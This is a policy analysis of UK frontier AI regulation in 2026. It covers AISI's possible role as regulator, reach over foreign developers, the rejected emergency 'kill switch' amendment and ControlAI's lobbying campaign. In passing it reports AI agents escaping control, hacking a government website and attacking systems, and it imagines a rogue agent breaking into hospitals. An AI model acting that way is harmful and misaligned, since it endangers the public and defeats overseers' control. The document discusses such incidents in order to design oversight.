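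The case for making the institute the regulator is mostly that it would help the institute survive changes of government. In the US, CAISI began as the AI Safety Institute under Joe Biden, and the Trump administration renamed it. By November it had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to the Associated Press. The bill would give it yet another name. An agency that each administration can redesign will struggle to recruit people for long projects. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role in advancing AI* argues for permanent authorisation and well-paid, nonpartisan experts.

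A place in law doesn't guarantee enough money. The US bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, double the $10 million that Congress allowed for 2026. Authorisation only permits the spending, and Congress decides separately how much to provide. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the bill, called the figure "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew what the centre would need.

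He also withdrew an amendment to remove a cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. The cap is a warning for British drafters, because a minister can quickly raise an informal staffing limit, but changing one written into an Act may take another Act. AISI has the opposite problem from its counterpart, with roughly eight times the money but no legal protection.

### Expertise and recruitment

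ControlAI's best argument is that AISI already has the necessary staff. No other British public body has tested dozens of frontier models, and a new regulator would need staff who could understand the results. If it hired its own testers, it would compete with AISI and AI companies for a small group of specialists. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with bringing top technical talent into government despite paying less than the private sector, which would be harder to do a second time.

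The new regulator wouldn't have to repeat AISI's work, though, because it could ask AISI to run the tests. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier laboratories, so a regulator for frontier models could be quite small. It would need lawyers, investigators and enough technical staff to question AISI's findings. The petition suggested placing AISI teams inside existing regulators, and the new one could host them too. A body that also handled individual complaints, as the human rights committee wants, would need many more people with different skills.

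Making AISI the regulator might also drive away some of the people who make it useful. A scientist who took a pay cut to study new models may not want to spend months preparing evidence for an appeal. AISI could hire other people for that work, but senior researchers would still have to defend their tests in court. Nobody seems to have asked them whether they would leave, so any estimate of how many would is a guess.

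On 10 November 2026, the Australian government announced that it would legislate for a new regulator, separate from the Australian AI Safety Institute, to enforce safety duties on frontier developers. The institute would supply technical expertise. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the government has not published a start date or the thresholds for deciding which companies the rules would cover. It is too early to tell whether this arrangement works, but Britain would not be the only country trying it.

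### Would companies stop trusting AISI?

The Tony Blair Institute objects to making AISI the regulator because it worries that companies would share less with a tester that could punish them. The think tank compares AISI to the National Physical Laboratory, which develops measurement standards that industry uses but doesn't issue fines.

AI companies, some of which contributed to the think tank's paper, have an interest in keeping AISI that way, but that doesn't make the argument wrong. AISI does depend on their cooperation, and Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described its path as delicate even before it had any legal powers.

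A separate regulator would protect companies' trust in AISI less than the Tony Blair Institute's paper implies. Under the paper's scheme, AISI's reports on compliance could lead to penalties. A company that expects AISI's report to lead to a fine has almost as much reason to be guarded as one that expects AISI to impose the fine.

Parliament dealt with a similar problem in the health service. The body that investigates serious patient safety incidents in England can demand information, but the law generally stops it from passing on what staff tell it, which helps them speak freely. A complete ban on sharing wouldn't suit AI, because the regulator would have to repeat AISI's tests to get usable evidence. A workable compromise would let AISI pass on test results and serious warnings while keeping engineers' informal explanations confidential. The companies would still lose some privacy, but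 they would know in advance what AISI could disclose.

### Independence from ministers

An AISI that could block a release would need more independence than it has now. It is part of the Cabinet Office, and a Prime Minister negotiating an investment with an AI company could press officials not to block that company's launch. ControlAI described its proposed regulator as independent but placed it under DSIT, which was also responsible for promoting the industry. Its American brief is more consistent, because it calls for an independent agency outside the Commerce Department.

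A statute would help only if it settled who appoints the director, who can dismiss them and who controls the budget. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government advisory body, was supposed to become independent but never did, which the Tony Blair Institute says made it less effective. AISI could end up in the same position if ministers keep saying they are considering its status.

Moving AISI further from ministers has a drawback. De Zoete and Burnikell could write to the Prime Minister about recursive self-improvement and have him read their letter out to MPs the next day. A regulator would probably have to be more careful about private conversations with a minister who had a stake in its decisions.

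AISI would also face a conflict of interest if it did both jobs. It would design the tests, decide what counted as a pass and defend its decisions when a company appealed. If it had approved a model that later caused harm, it would have a reason to play down mistakes in its own testing. It also has a research partnership with Google DeepMind, which it would regulate. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* recommends separating the people who define "safe" from those who carry out evaluations, and keeping industry money out of the definition. Companies could still help pay for testing, an option the Tony Blair Institute wanted the government to explore.

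The Commons committee's division of work, summarised by SCL, assigns responsibility more clearly than ControlAI's scheme, because ministers would set the limits and a separate regulator would enforce them. In the water company example, voters could blame ministers for too lax a limit, and the developer could challenge the regulator's decision without asking AISI to judge its own work.

### How long would a new regulator take?

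Creating a separate regulator would take longer than giving the role to AISI, which already has premises, staff and working relationships with the developers. The Tony Blair Institute expected a new regulatory function to take several years to set up, a long time given AISI's warning that models may soon outpace the means of controlling them.

Making AISI the regulator may save less time than it appears to. Ofcom was a large, established regulator when the Online Safety Act became law in October 2023, but the first major duties on platforms did not take effect until March 2025 because Ofcom first had to consult and write detailed codes. AISI would have to do the same, and it has never written binding rules or run an enforcement case.

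The Tony Blair Institute proposed that ministers impose penalties as a stopgap, but warned that this could politicise enforcement. The worry is fair, since ministers would be judging companies whose investment they wanted. Still, a temporary power to delay a release, with a right of appeal and an expiry date in the Act, seems better than having no power for several years.

Parliament could do this in stages with one Act. AISI's right of access could begin almost at once, because it needs few new staff and no agreed definition of an unsafe model. The same Act could create the regulator and set a date for it to take over from ministers. Britain set up its nuclear safety regulator in a similar way. The Office for Nuclear Regulation started work in 2011 inside the Health and Safety Executive and became a separate statutory body in 2014.

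## Whether a British law could control models built abroad

A regulator that can forbid a launch also needs a way to make the developer obey. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted that most leading models come from American and Chinese firms, which it called "outwith the UK's jurisdictional reach". A training run in Texas is beyond that reach, but the phrase is too sweeping for the companies themselves, because Parliament often makes rules for foreign firms that do business in Britain. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill covers companies that provide certain services in the UK wherever they are established, according to Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*. In November 2026 ministers announced a law on forced labour and other abuses in supply chains that would apply to overseas businesses with a UK turnover of at least £350 million, techUK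 reported.

Such a law would be hard to enforce against developers with no presence in Britain. In October 2025 Ofcom fined 4chan, an American message board with no British office, £20,000 under the Online Safety Act, and 4chan refused to pay. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta would find it harder to refuse, because they all have London offices and British customers. A Chinese developer that publishes its model online and does no business in Britain could ignore a fine as easily as 4chan did.

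### Sales, staff, data centres and public contracts

Parliament's broadest power over models built abroad is to regulate their sale in Britain. An Act could ban a company from selling a model in Britain until AISI had tested it, which could keep a badly protected model out of British schools and offices. The ban could not stop a criminal in another country from using the same model to attack a British hospital, and it would do nothing about a model that escaped during a test in California.

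A company could also respond by selling late or not at all. Smith cites the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. She blames regulatory friction. But the UK had no frontier law, so European-style rules would probably delay or withhold closer to an extra four releases in every 100, the difference between the two figures. The two most serious interruptions to British access in 2026, in June and September, came from Washington.

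Even a short delay could matter if the model is good at finding security flaws. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told MPs that two pilot schemes had used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in the software of 18 government departments. A sensible restriction on sales would therefore let government security teams use a model before the public could buy it.

Offices and staff in Britain matter mainly because of Google DeepMind. According to the Society for Computers & Law, the Commons committee wants a regulator that can pause high-risk training and testing. That power would have most effect on work directed from London. An Act could also protect British employees who report dangers. They often work with colleagues in California, so they might know about experiments that British inspectors could not visit. But Google DeepMind's American parent company could move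 a project out of London, and stricter British rules would give it more reason to do so.

Inspectors can visit a data centre in Britain, and a court can order its operator to switch off a system. The cyber bill will regulate data centres above a certain size as essential services, a minister told peers in a speech published by Westminster Brief. Those rules cover network security, but a frontier law could also require operators to stop running a dangerous model when ordered to. That requirement would not apply to a model hosted in Virginia, even though a customer in Leeds can use it just as easily as one hosted in Britain.

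Public contracts are the simplest to use, because the government can set conditions as a buyer. It could refuse to use a model in the health service or a benefits office until AISI had tested it, and require the supplier to report incidents. A company that didn't want the contract could ignore the conditions, and the rest of the economy could keep using its products.

Open-weight models escape most of these controls. The committee warned that these models are cheap and easy to adopt, and that Chinese developers are releasing more of them. A British regulator could order a data centre to stop hosting one, or a bank to stop using it, but could not stop its original release in China.

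### How the EU, California and New York reach foreign companies

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, and a company outside the EU must appoint a representative there. For the most powerful models, Article 55 requires continuing risk assessment, good cybersecurity and prompt reports of serious incidents, as TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents* explained. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and order a model's withdrawal from the market. California's law covers developers according to the computing power they use for training, wherever they are based, and reserves its heaviest duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. Its maximum penalty is only $1 million per violation. New York's law is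 due to take effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 covers models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state. All three laws rely heavily on assessments and reports, which a foreign company can supply without moving its staff or computers.

Britain could copy this approach, but it would have less bargaining power. The EU has about 450 million people to Britain's 70 million, and California is home to several of the main developers. American rules may also change again. Anthropic has given members of Congress a draft federal bill that would override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). If a British Act accepted the same safety reports as the EU or the United States, it would add little to developers' costs, so they would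 have little reason to stay away.

### The emergency shutdown power

Campaigners have also proposed an emergency power for cases where waiting for a safety report would be no use. Alex Sobel put the first version to the Commons by early June 2026, three months before he introduced his bill to ban superintelligence. Eleven other MPs sponsored the proposal, including two Conservatives and the Plaid Cymru MP Ben Lake. ControlAI says it advised on the text.

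The clause drafted by Sobel (2026), in *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, would have allowed regulations giving ministers a power to shut down a data centre, or an AI system it was running. A minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe all of the following:

- There was a security or operational failure in an important computer network.
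- An AI system had caused it or contributed to it, whether or not a person was directing the system.
- The failure posed a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe and large-scale harm to human life.

Data centres would have had to install the equipment needed to obey an order, keep a secure line to the minister and hold regular drills. The minister would have had to report to Parliament within seven days of giving an order. If officials closed premises or turned off systems to enforce the rules, the company could have asked the High Court to cancel the requirements or award compensation.

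Suppose an AI agent in a data centre near London starts breaking into hospital systems and its owner can't stop it. The minister could have ordered the data centre to cut it off. If the agent had been running on rented computers in Virginia, the order would have had no force there. The minister would also have needed to know which system was responsible, and OpenAI took about a week to identify its own agents after the Hugging Face attack.

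The clause also covered only AI systems available to essential services or to a substantial number of people in the UK. It would not have covered an unreleased model that escaped from a developer's test, even if the model was running in a British data centre. Sobel tabled the clause before the Hugging Face attack, which may explain why it suited that kind of incident so poorly.

The Commons sent the bill to the Lords without the clause. In the same debates, on 16 June, MPs voted 255 to 77 against making ministers publish a strategy on reliance on foreign technology (Valerie Vaz MP, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026).

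Lord Clement-Jones tried again in the Lords in September. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reported that he called the power a "vital safety net" for halting a runaway system before it damaged national infrastructure. According to Mondaq (2026), the Lords amendments would also have let ministers close premises.

The government rejected a call for an AI "kill switch" on 11 September. LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack by rogue AI* (2026) quotes a government spokesperson as saying that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off", and reports the spokesperson's argument that blocking models in the UK would not stop anyone developing or misusing them elsewhere.

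Both statements are true, but Clement-Jones had asked only for a way to stop a particular system during an emergency. The government's reply is a stronger objection to the idea that such a power could protect Britain from every dangerous model in the world.

An executive at the software company ThoughtSpot made a more practical objection in TechRadar. He argued that no shutdown power would have prevented the incidents that AI agents caused in 2026, and that switching off shared systems would disrupt everyone else using them. He wanted companies to know which networks and passwords each agent could reach, and to be able to cut off one agent at a time. This is good advice on prevention, but Clement-Jones wanted the power for cases where prevention had failed. The disruption to other customers is a stronger argument, especially against closing a whole data centre. However, Sobel's clause would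 also have let a minister switch off a single AI system.

The government may already be taking some of this power through clause 43 of the cyber bill, which lets ministers direct regulated companies to deal with risks to national security. Those companies will include large data centres. On a plain reading, such a direction could require an operator to switch off an AI system. Clement-Jones complained that ministers lacked a *clear* power to do so, and clarity matters to an operator who has to cut off a paying customer within minutes. Clause 43 also can't help if the operator has never practised a shutdown.

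Mondaq noted that government opposition made the amendment much less likely to become law but did not automatically defeat it. The TechRadar article treated the proposal as finished. Ministers gave no sign of changing their minds before the bill went back to the Commons in late November.

### What ministers and peers added or tried to add

Ministers were meanwhile seeking a different power over foreign technology. UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026) includes a government proposal for "vendor-related directions". These would let ministers order a power company or another provider of essential services to stop using, disable or remove a product that created a risk to national security, wherever in the world its supplier was.

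The power ministers were seeking, to make essential services turn off a foreign AI product, avoids much of the problem of jurisdiction because the order goes to the British customer. A court in London can punish a British power company far more easily than a developer in San Francisco or Hangzhou. Ministers could even use the power against an open-weight model, by forbidding essential services to run it. They could not use it to protect a small business or stop a criminal, and they would first have to recognise the danger. Their request for the power is also somewhat at odds with the government's reply to Clement-Jones.

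On 19 October the government tabled a separate amendment on AI incidents. This is apparently the clause that Smith believes would let ministers inspect and test foreign developers. She argues that a developer could count as a critical supplier if an energy company or data centre used its model, even an open-weight one. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* described a narrower purpose, to understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats. Ministers would settle the details in later regulations after consulting industry.

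In *Cyber security*, Miller also gave a narrow account of the clause the Lords had added to the bill. He works for HelmGuard, a company with an interest in stricter monitoring of AI agents. He wrote that the clause would let the government gather information when an incident resulted from a "loss of oversight or control" of an agent. When Chi Onwurah asked the minister for an example in late November, the minister said he might have to write to her. According to Miller, companies would report near misses only voluntarily, although Narayan had said on 12 October that the government was considering how to get them reported.

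On this evidence, the clause looks more like a power to investigate accidents than a frontier AI law. Smith may still be right if ministers use later regulations to require testing, but a foreign developer could then either comply or leave the British market, as it could under any British sales rule.

Peers wanted to go further. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* reported that Lord Tarassenko had proposed statutory powers for AISI and Lord Birt a single Office for Cyber Resilience. Ministers were resisting a single regulator. Baroness Kidron and Clement-Jones tabled a short amendment, listed in UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, that would add "an AI product or service" to the digital services the bill covers. They meant it mainly to test the government's intentions, but if adopted, it would have been the most direct way to put security duties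 on foreign AI companies with British customers before one of their products caused an incident.

### Act at home first, or seek an agreement first?

Burnham wants the G20 to agree on his Manchester Compact before Britain legislates further. The best argument for waiting is that Britain can't win a direct conflict with the United States over an American company. If a British Act required Anthropic to hand over a model and the American government forbade it, Anthropic would almost certainly obey the American government.

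Something similar happened in September without a British Act, when Washington asked developers to withhold their new models from AISI. Narayan said ministers had kept AISI's access through weeks of talks with the laboratories and the American government, including a meeting between developers and the King at Dumfries House in Scotland. A legal right of access could not have replaced the talks, but it would have given the companies a reason to object to Washington's request, since complying could have cost them British sales.

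American legislation could also help Britain in ways that a British Act can't. Under Anthropic's draft, outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger to the Commerce Department. The department could ask a federal judge to halt a model, but only if the model might soon cause over $1 billion of damage or leave more than 50 people dead or badly hurt. Those are high thresholds, and Baker Botts describes the text as an early draft competing with several others. If Congress passed something like it, an agreement to share the reports might be more useful to AISI than a British right to demand them.

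Supporters of acting at home first say that Britain will be more persuasive if it has already accepted the rules it recommends. The Climate Change Act 2008, which made Britain the first country with a legally binding long-term target for cutting emissions, later served as a model for New Zealand. It did not get the United States or China to pass similar laws, and global emissions kept rising. A British frontier law would probably have similar influence, strongest among medium-sized countries that already wanted to act. That could still be worth having, because if Britain, the EU and Australia all required the same safety evidence, a developer that refused to provide it would lose a large part of its market.

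Some commentators think Britain can be a broker instead. Robert Booth of The Guardian, quoted by The Week, compared the role Burnham wants to Harold Macmillan's as a go-between for Kennedy and Khrushchev. But Macmillan's Britain had its own nuclear weapons and was one of the three countries that negotiated the 1963 test ban, whereas the leading AI laboratory in Britain today belongs to an American company. Tom Ough of UnHerd thinks Britain could narrow the gap by building on open-weight models and greatly expanding its data centres, which would take years. For now, AISI's skill at testing is the main thing Britain can offer other governments.

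Seeking an agreement first would delay a British law, but Britain would still need one. G20 declarations don't bind companies, and even a treaty normally has no force in British courts until Parliament puts it into an Act. If Burnham gets his compact in November 2027, ministers will need legislation before they can enforce it against a developer.

Whether Britain legislates or negotiates first also matters less than it seems. The Commons committee wants its bill in the next parliamentary session, so even a fairly quick one would probably still be in Parliament when the G20 leaders meet. Ministers could draft the bill while they negotiate and amend it to match whatever they agree. They need another country's consent to pause a training run in the United States or stop a Chinese developer from publishing a model, but they can protect whistleblowers in London, require British companies to report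 near misses, and make British data centres practise a shutdown without it.

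## What the campaigning achieved

ControlAI had no contacts in Parliament when it began approaching MPs and peers in late 2024. Less than two years later, its supporters included a former defence secretary and a former AI minister, and a Labour MP had taken its draft bill to the Commons. The government had still not introduced a frontier AI bill of its own, so any influence the campaign had was limited to smaller changes.

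### How ControlAI recruited politicians

ControlAI relied mainly on private meetings. About three of its nine to fifteen staff worked on the UK Parliament. They contacted politicians cold, briefed those who replied on the risk of human extinction from superintelligence, and asked them to sign a short statement. They then encouraged signatories to speak publicly and act in Parliament. These details come from a study that lgonza and a co-author, both members of the volunteer group Torchbearer Community, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum.

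ControlAI had more than 100 signatories by December 2025 and 125 by 5 May 2026. Of the 125, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost evenly between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures. By then ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings, and 48.5% of the politicians it met who weren't already supporters signed afterwards. That rate is high, but politicians who agree to a meeting about human extinction are probably more open to the idea than those who decline.

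The public played a smaller part. ControlAI offers an online tool for writing to MPs and runs local groups for supporters. About a quarter of the more than 200,000 people on its mailing list are British, and they had sent over 10,000 emails. According to the study, the emails led to between five and ten signatures, or at least 1,000 emails for each one.

Some supporters put written questions to ministers. On 11 September 2026 Lord Goldsmith asked what the government was discussing with other countries about superintelligence. The Foreign Office's answer, published by UK Parliament, repeated that existing regulators should oversee most AI at the point of use. Such questions seldom change a minister's position, but they do put it on the record.

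ControlAI also sought press coverage and famous supporters, including the actor Stephen Fry. Articles by sympathisers sometimes overstated what Labour had promised in its 2024 manifesto. In LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), a Labour writer quoted the promise of binding regulation, then called for a bill to make the pursuit of superintelligence illegal, which Labour had not promised.

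### PauseAI, the think tanks and the money

PauseAI relies more on volunteers and street protest. In June 2025 its supporters held a mock trial of Google DeepMind outside the company's London offices over the late safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two months later PauseAI published the letter from 60 parliamentarians accusing the company of breaking its Seoul promises. The letter and related questions from journalists got Google to say more about AISI's role. This was a modest result, but more specific than what most campaigning on AI has produced.

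Think tanks mostly contributed designs for a bill and evidence. The Tony Blair Institute proposed a narrow bill while ministers were still drafting theirs, and the Ada Lovelace Institute gave Lord Holmes and the Joint Committee on Human Rights arguments for a broad one. Their work is easier to trace than a private briefing because it appears in committee evidence and peers' speeches.

ControlAI's best-known backer is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, according to TechRepublic's *UK Politicians Push for Tougher AI Controls* (2025) and City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*. Neither outlet reports how much he gave. Tallinn was also an early investor in Anthropic, which the campaign could hurt. The Tony Blair Institute's largest donor is the foundation of Larry Ellison, whose company Oracle rents computing power to AI developers. The Nuffield Foundation, a charity, set up and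 funds the Ada Lovelace Institute.

Technology companies had much better access to ministers than any of the campaigners. From official disclosures, lgonza and the co-author counted at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with industry between October 2024 and December 2025, including 314 at DSIT. ControlAI had about one meeting, and none at DSIT. Ministers meet companies for many reasons, including investment, so the count doesn't show that anyone lobbied against the bill. It does show that ControlAI had little contact with the people who would decide. Its staff spent most of their time with backbenchers and peers, who can't introduce a government bill.

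### What a signature commits a politician to

In their short, three-paragraph statement, the signatories first note that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company chiefs have said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. They then praise specialised AI and describe superintelligence as a threat to national and global security. Finally, they say that Britain can manage the risks if the government keeps its promise of binding rules for the most powerful systems.

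A Labour MP can sign the statement without going beyond the party's manifesto. It does not call for a ban, licensing or a statutory AISI.

The campaign's supporters want different things. In *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, the Labour peer Luciana Berger, who leads the campaign in Parliament, told Ahmed (2026) that success would include serious investment in Britain's own AI capabilities. Viscount Camrose, the former AI minister, wants binding global rules that require testing and off-switches for very powerful models. Lord Clement-Jones supports Holmes's idea of a law covering all AI.

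Support shrank when ControlAI's allies asked for something specific. Only eleven other MPs joined Sobel when he tabled the emergency shutdown amendment in March 2026, although ControlAI had roughly 46 MPs on its list by early May. But more than 70 MPs and peers signed the September letter supporting his bill, three days after ministers had rejected a ban. Even if all of them had also signed the statement, up to a quarter of ControlAI's Westminster supporters did not sign the letter, but many of the others were evidently willing to support more than the statement required.

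### Was the recruitment unusually fast?

lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns, on subjects from climate change to Palestine. For each, they recorded how many people it recruited, how long that took, how many staff it had and what advantages it started with. They also rated how demanding its request was and how new its subject was. They concluded that ControlAI's speed was at or near the top of the group, with fewer resources than any comparable campaign, and recommended that donors give it more money.

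Several of the comparisons are poor. Greenpeace collected pledges from voters, and the Palestine Solidarity Campaign recruited local councillors. Results UK, an anti-poverty charity, built its parliamentary network over 40 years, so its average rate is a poor guide to how quickly it recruited at the start. The most useful comparisons are with three campaigns that asked MPs to back a particular demand. The monthly rates below are calculated from the study's figures.

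| Campaign | Demand | MPs | Period | MPs a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Binding rules for the most powerful AI | About 46 | 16 months | 2.9 |
| Zero Hour | A climate and nature bill | 192 | About 5½ years | 2.9 |
| People's Pledge | A referendum on EU membership | 87 | About 12 months | 7.3 |
| The Big Ask (Friends of the Earth) | A climate change law | 412 | 3½ years | 9.8 |

ControlAI recruited MPs about as fast as Zero Hour and much more slowly than the other two. It overtakes the People's Pledge only if its total includes peers and the 32 devolved politicians, who can't vote on a Westminster bill. The study's claim that ControlAI reached 8.9% of all parliamentarians also looks too high. The 93 signatories at Westminster make up between 6% and 7% of the two Houses, and the 8.9% seems to include devolved politicians among the signatories but not in the total number of parliamentarians.

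The claim about efficiency is better supported. The People's Pledge had a wealthy chairman, a sympathetic press and a cause that 61% of the public already supported. Friends of the Earth got about 200,000 people to write to their MPs, and counted signatures on an early day motion, which an MP can sign with almost no effort. ControlAI had a handful of staff and a subject that few politicians had considered. However, the study rates ControlAI's request as highly demanding, which is too high a rating for a statement that Labour MPs could sign while following party policy.

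The two authors disclose their conflict of interest. Some of ControlAI's staff founded Torchbearer Community and belong to it, and ControlAI supplied much of the data and commented on a draft. Nobody independent has checked the figures, though none of this makes them wrong.

A better test is whether the government took up the law each campaign wanted. Eighteen months after Friends of the Earth launched the Big Ask, the government put a climate change bill in the Queen's Speech. The King's Speech of May 2026 left out an AI bill, nearly eighteen months into ControlAI's campaign. The climate campaigners had an advantage that ControlAI lacked, because the Conservative leader David Cameron was competing with Labour for green voters and backed their bill.

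### What the public wants

Campaigners say the public supports them. In an exchange published by UK Parliament, a peer told the Lords that nine in ten people in Britain clearly wanted mandatory AI standards. The minister responded by discussing infrastructure and the development of the country's own capabilities.

The figure is close to one published in March 2025 by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI and data science. Their survey covered a representative sample of 3,513 UK residents in late 2024. Of these, 88% thought it important for the government or regulators to have the power to stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm to the public, and 72% said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% two years earlier.

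The 88% figure shows less than it seems to, because few people would oppose letting the government stop a seriously harmful product of any kind. Like the polls Ritchie cites, the survey was about AI in general, not frontier models, and respondents did not have to consider the possible drawbacks of regulation. The sampling was sound, but the Ada Lovelace Institute is not a neutral sponsor because it wants stronger regulation.

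In January 2025, ControlAI commissioned YouGov to ask about proposals closer to its own. TIME reported that, of 2,344 British adults, 87% supported making developers prove their systems were safe before release, and 60% supported banning the development of AI smarter than humans. Clients choose what a poll asks, which usually helps their case. Even so, support for the ban was 27 points lower than for the safety rule, and the ban is also the less popular of the two in Parliament.

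Neither survey measured how people rank AI against other problems. Ipsos polls the public every month, asking people to name in their own words the most important issues facing Britain. For most of 2025, immigration, the economy and the health service were near the top, and AI was not. This helps to explain why ministers could delay a popular law with little political damage. The attacks and escaped agents of 2026 may have made people more worried about AI, but worried voters can still base their vote on other issues, such as hospital waiting lists.

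### Ben Lake's debate

On 19 November 2026 the Plaid Cymru MP Ben Lake, a sponsor of Sobel's shutdown amendment, led a Commons debate on the risks of advanced AI. Mansfield (2026), in *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*, had said it would take place on the evening of 26 October.

Davies (2026) reported that Ben Lake's debate on regulating advanced AI was the first on the subject in the main Commons chamber. Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, had already led a debate on AI safety in Westminster Hall, the Commons' second debating room, on 10 December 2025 (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Lake also spoke in that debate, and the minister told him and others that Britain was working closely with its allies on security.

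In November Lake argued that regulation had fallen behind increasingly autonomous systems, according to Nation.Cymru's *Plaid Cymru MP urges Burnham to push for global AI safeguards*. Before the debate he had said he would call for binding rules on the most powerful systems, restrictions on "runaway machine intelligence", and British leadership of an international effort through the G20. Burnham had already promised in September to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda. The government did not change its position on the other two demands. In its reply to the Joint Committee, sent the day after the debate, it again relied on existing regulators.

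Backbench debates of this kind don't bind the government. Lake's debate let MPs put their concerns on the record eleven days before the Prime Minister expressed some of the same ones.

### Did campaigners change ministers' minds?

The campaign's clearest effects are in Parliament, where ControlAI gave MPs and peers detailed legislation to debate. It wrote the bill that Sobel introduced and advised on the shutdown amendment. It also supported Lord Hunt's debate on a moratorium. MPs and peers would probably have discussed superintelligence anyway. When Lord Fairfax opened the other Lords debate of January 2026, published by Parallel Parliament, he cited a warning from the head of MI5 about AI systems that might evade human control.

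Ministers' language also changed a great deal in 2026. In January, when asked about the promised bill, Narayan said that the government "does not speculate on legislation ahead of future parliamentary sessions", according to UK Parliament. By October he was talking about "the age of superintelligence". In December, when Times Radio asked him about human extinction, he said he was "incredibly worried about it", Lynch reported in *AI minister says he's worried about risk of human extinction*.

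ControlAI had been using this vocabulary for nearly two years, but Narayan gave other reasons for his concern. In the October speech, covered in LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns*, he pointed to an OpenAI agent that had hacked an Australian government website, and said a breach of Britain's defences was likely. His conclusion also differed from ControlAI's. In the December interview, he went straight from the danger to arguing that Britain needed to build more of the technology itself.

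Warnings from inside AI companies also had an effect. In September the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, saying that the race to build self-improving superintelligence was "gambling with our lives". His colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Darren Jones, who had accused the EU of regulating AI badly, then called for a treaty on the safe development of superintelligence, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. ControlAI's staff had been making similar arguments to politicians since 2024, but the arguments were harder to dismiss when they came from Anthropic's own researchers.

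In the transcript published by Byrne, Burnham said his intervention came from conversations with leading people in the AI laboratories, from AISI, and from talks with other leaders. He also cited the sharp rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks in November, but did not mention campaigners in that answer. The omission alone is weak evidence that they did not influence him, because prime ministers seldom admit to giving in to pressure groups, and ControlAI had briefed Downing Street before Burnham took office.

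The timing suggests that events influenced the government more than the campaign did. ControlAI spent a year and a half collecting signatures before the Hugging Face break-in, and in that time the government dropped its bill from the legislative programme. Campaigners had been pressing Burnham for months when he gave his warning on 30 November, three days after the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions and one day after AISI wrote to him.

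The campaigners' best claim to have influenced Burnham directly concerns the G20. The September letter asked him to use Britain's presidency to seek an agreement on superintelligence, and that month he promised to put AI at the top of the agenda. But Anthropic withheld a model from AISI and its researchers issued their warnings in the same month, so it is unclear whether the letter led to his promise.

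The campaigners have not yet changed the law. The Commons left the shutdown clause out of the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, and the government opposed Sobel's bill. The closest thing to a result is the clause on AI incidents that ministers tabled to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on 19 October. Sobel had tried to add AI powers to that bill seven months earlier, which may have shown ministers that it was a convenient place for such powers. But the government's clause is mainly for investigating incidents in which people lose control of an AI agent, and several that had just happened explain the clause better than Sobel's amendment does.

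The campaign may have mattered most as preparation. When OpenAI's agents broke out in July, MPs already had a shutdown clause, a network of briefed colleagues, and a group ready to help them write a bill. Sobel was calling for a ban in print that month. Without the campaign, the incidents would still have alarmed MPs, but MPs would have had fewer specific proposals to put to ministers.

At Prime Minister's Questions on 2 December, Ed Davey, leader of the Liberal Democrats, the third-largest party in the Commons, asked Burnham to "lead the charge for a global pause on superintelligent AI". Burnham replied that ministers would begin the conversation at the G20 summit in Miami later that month.
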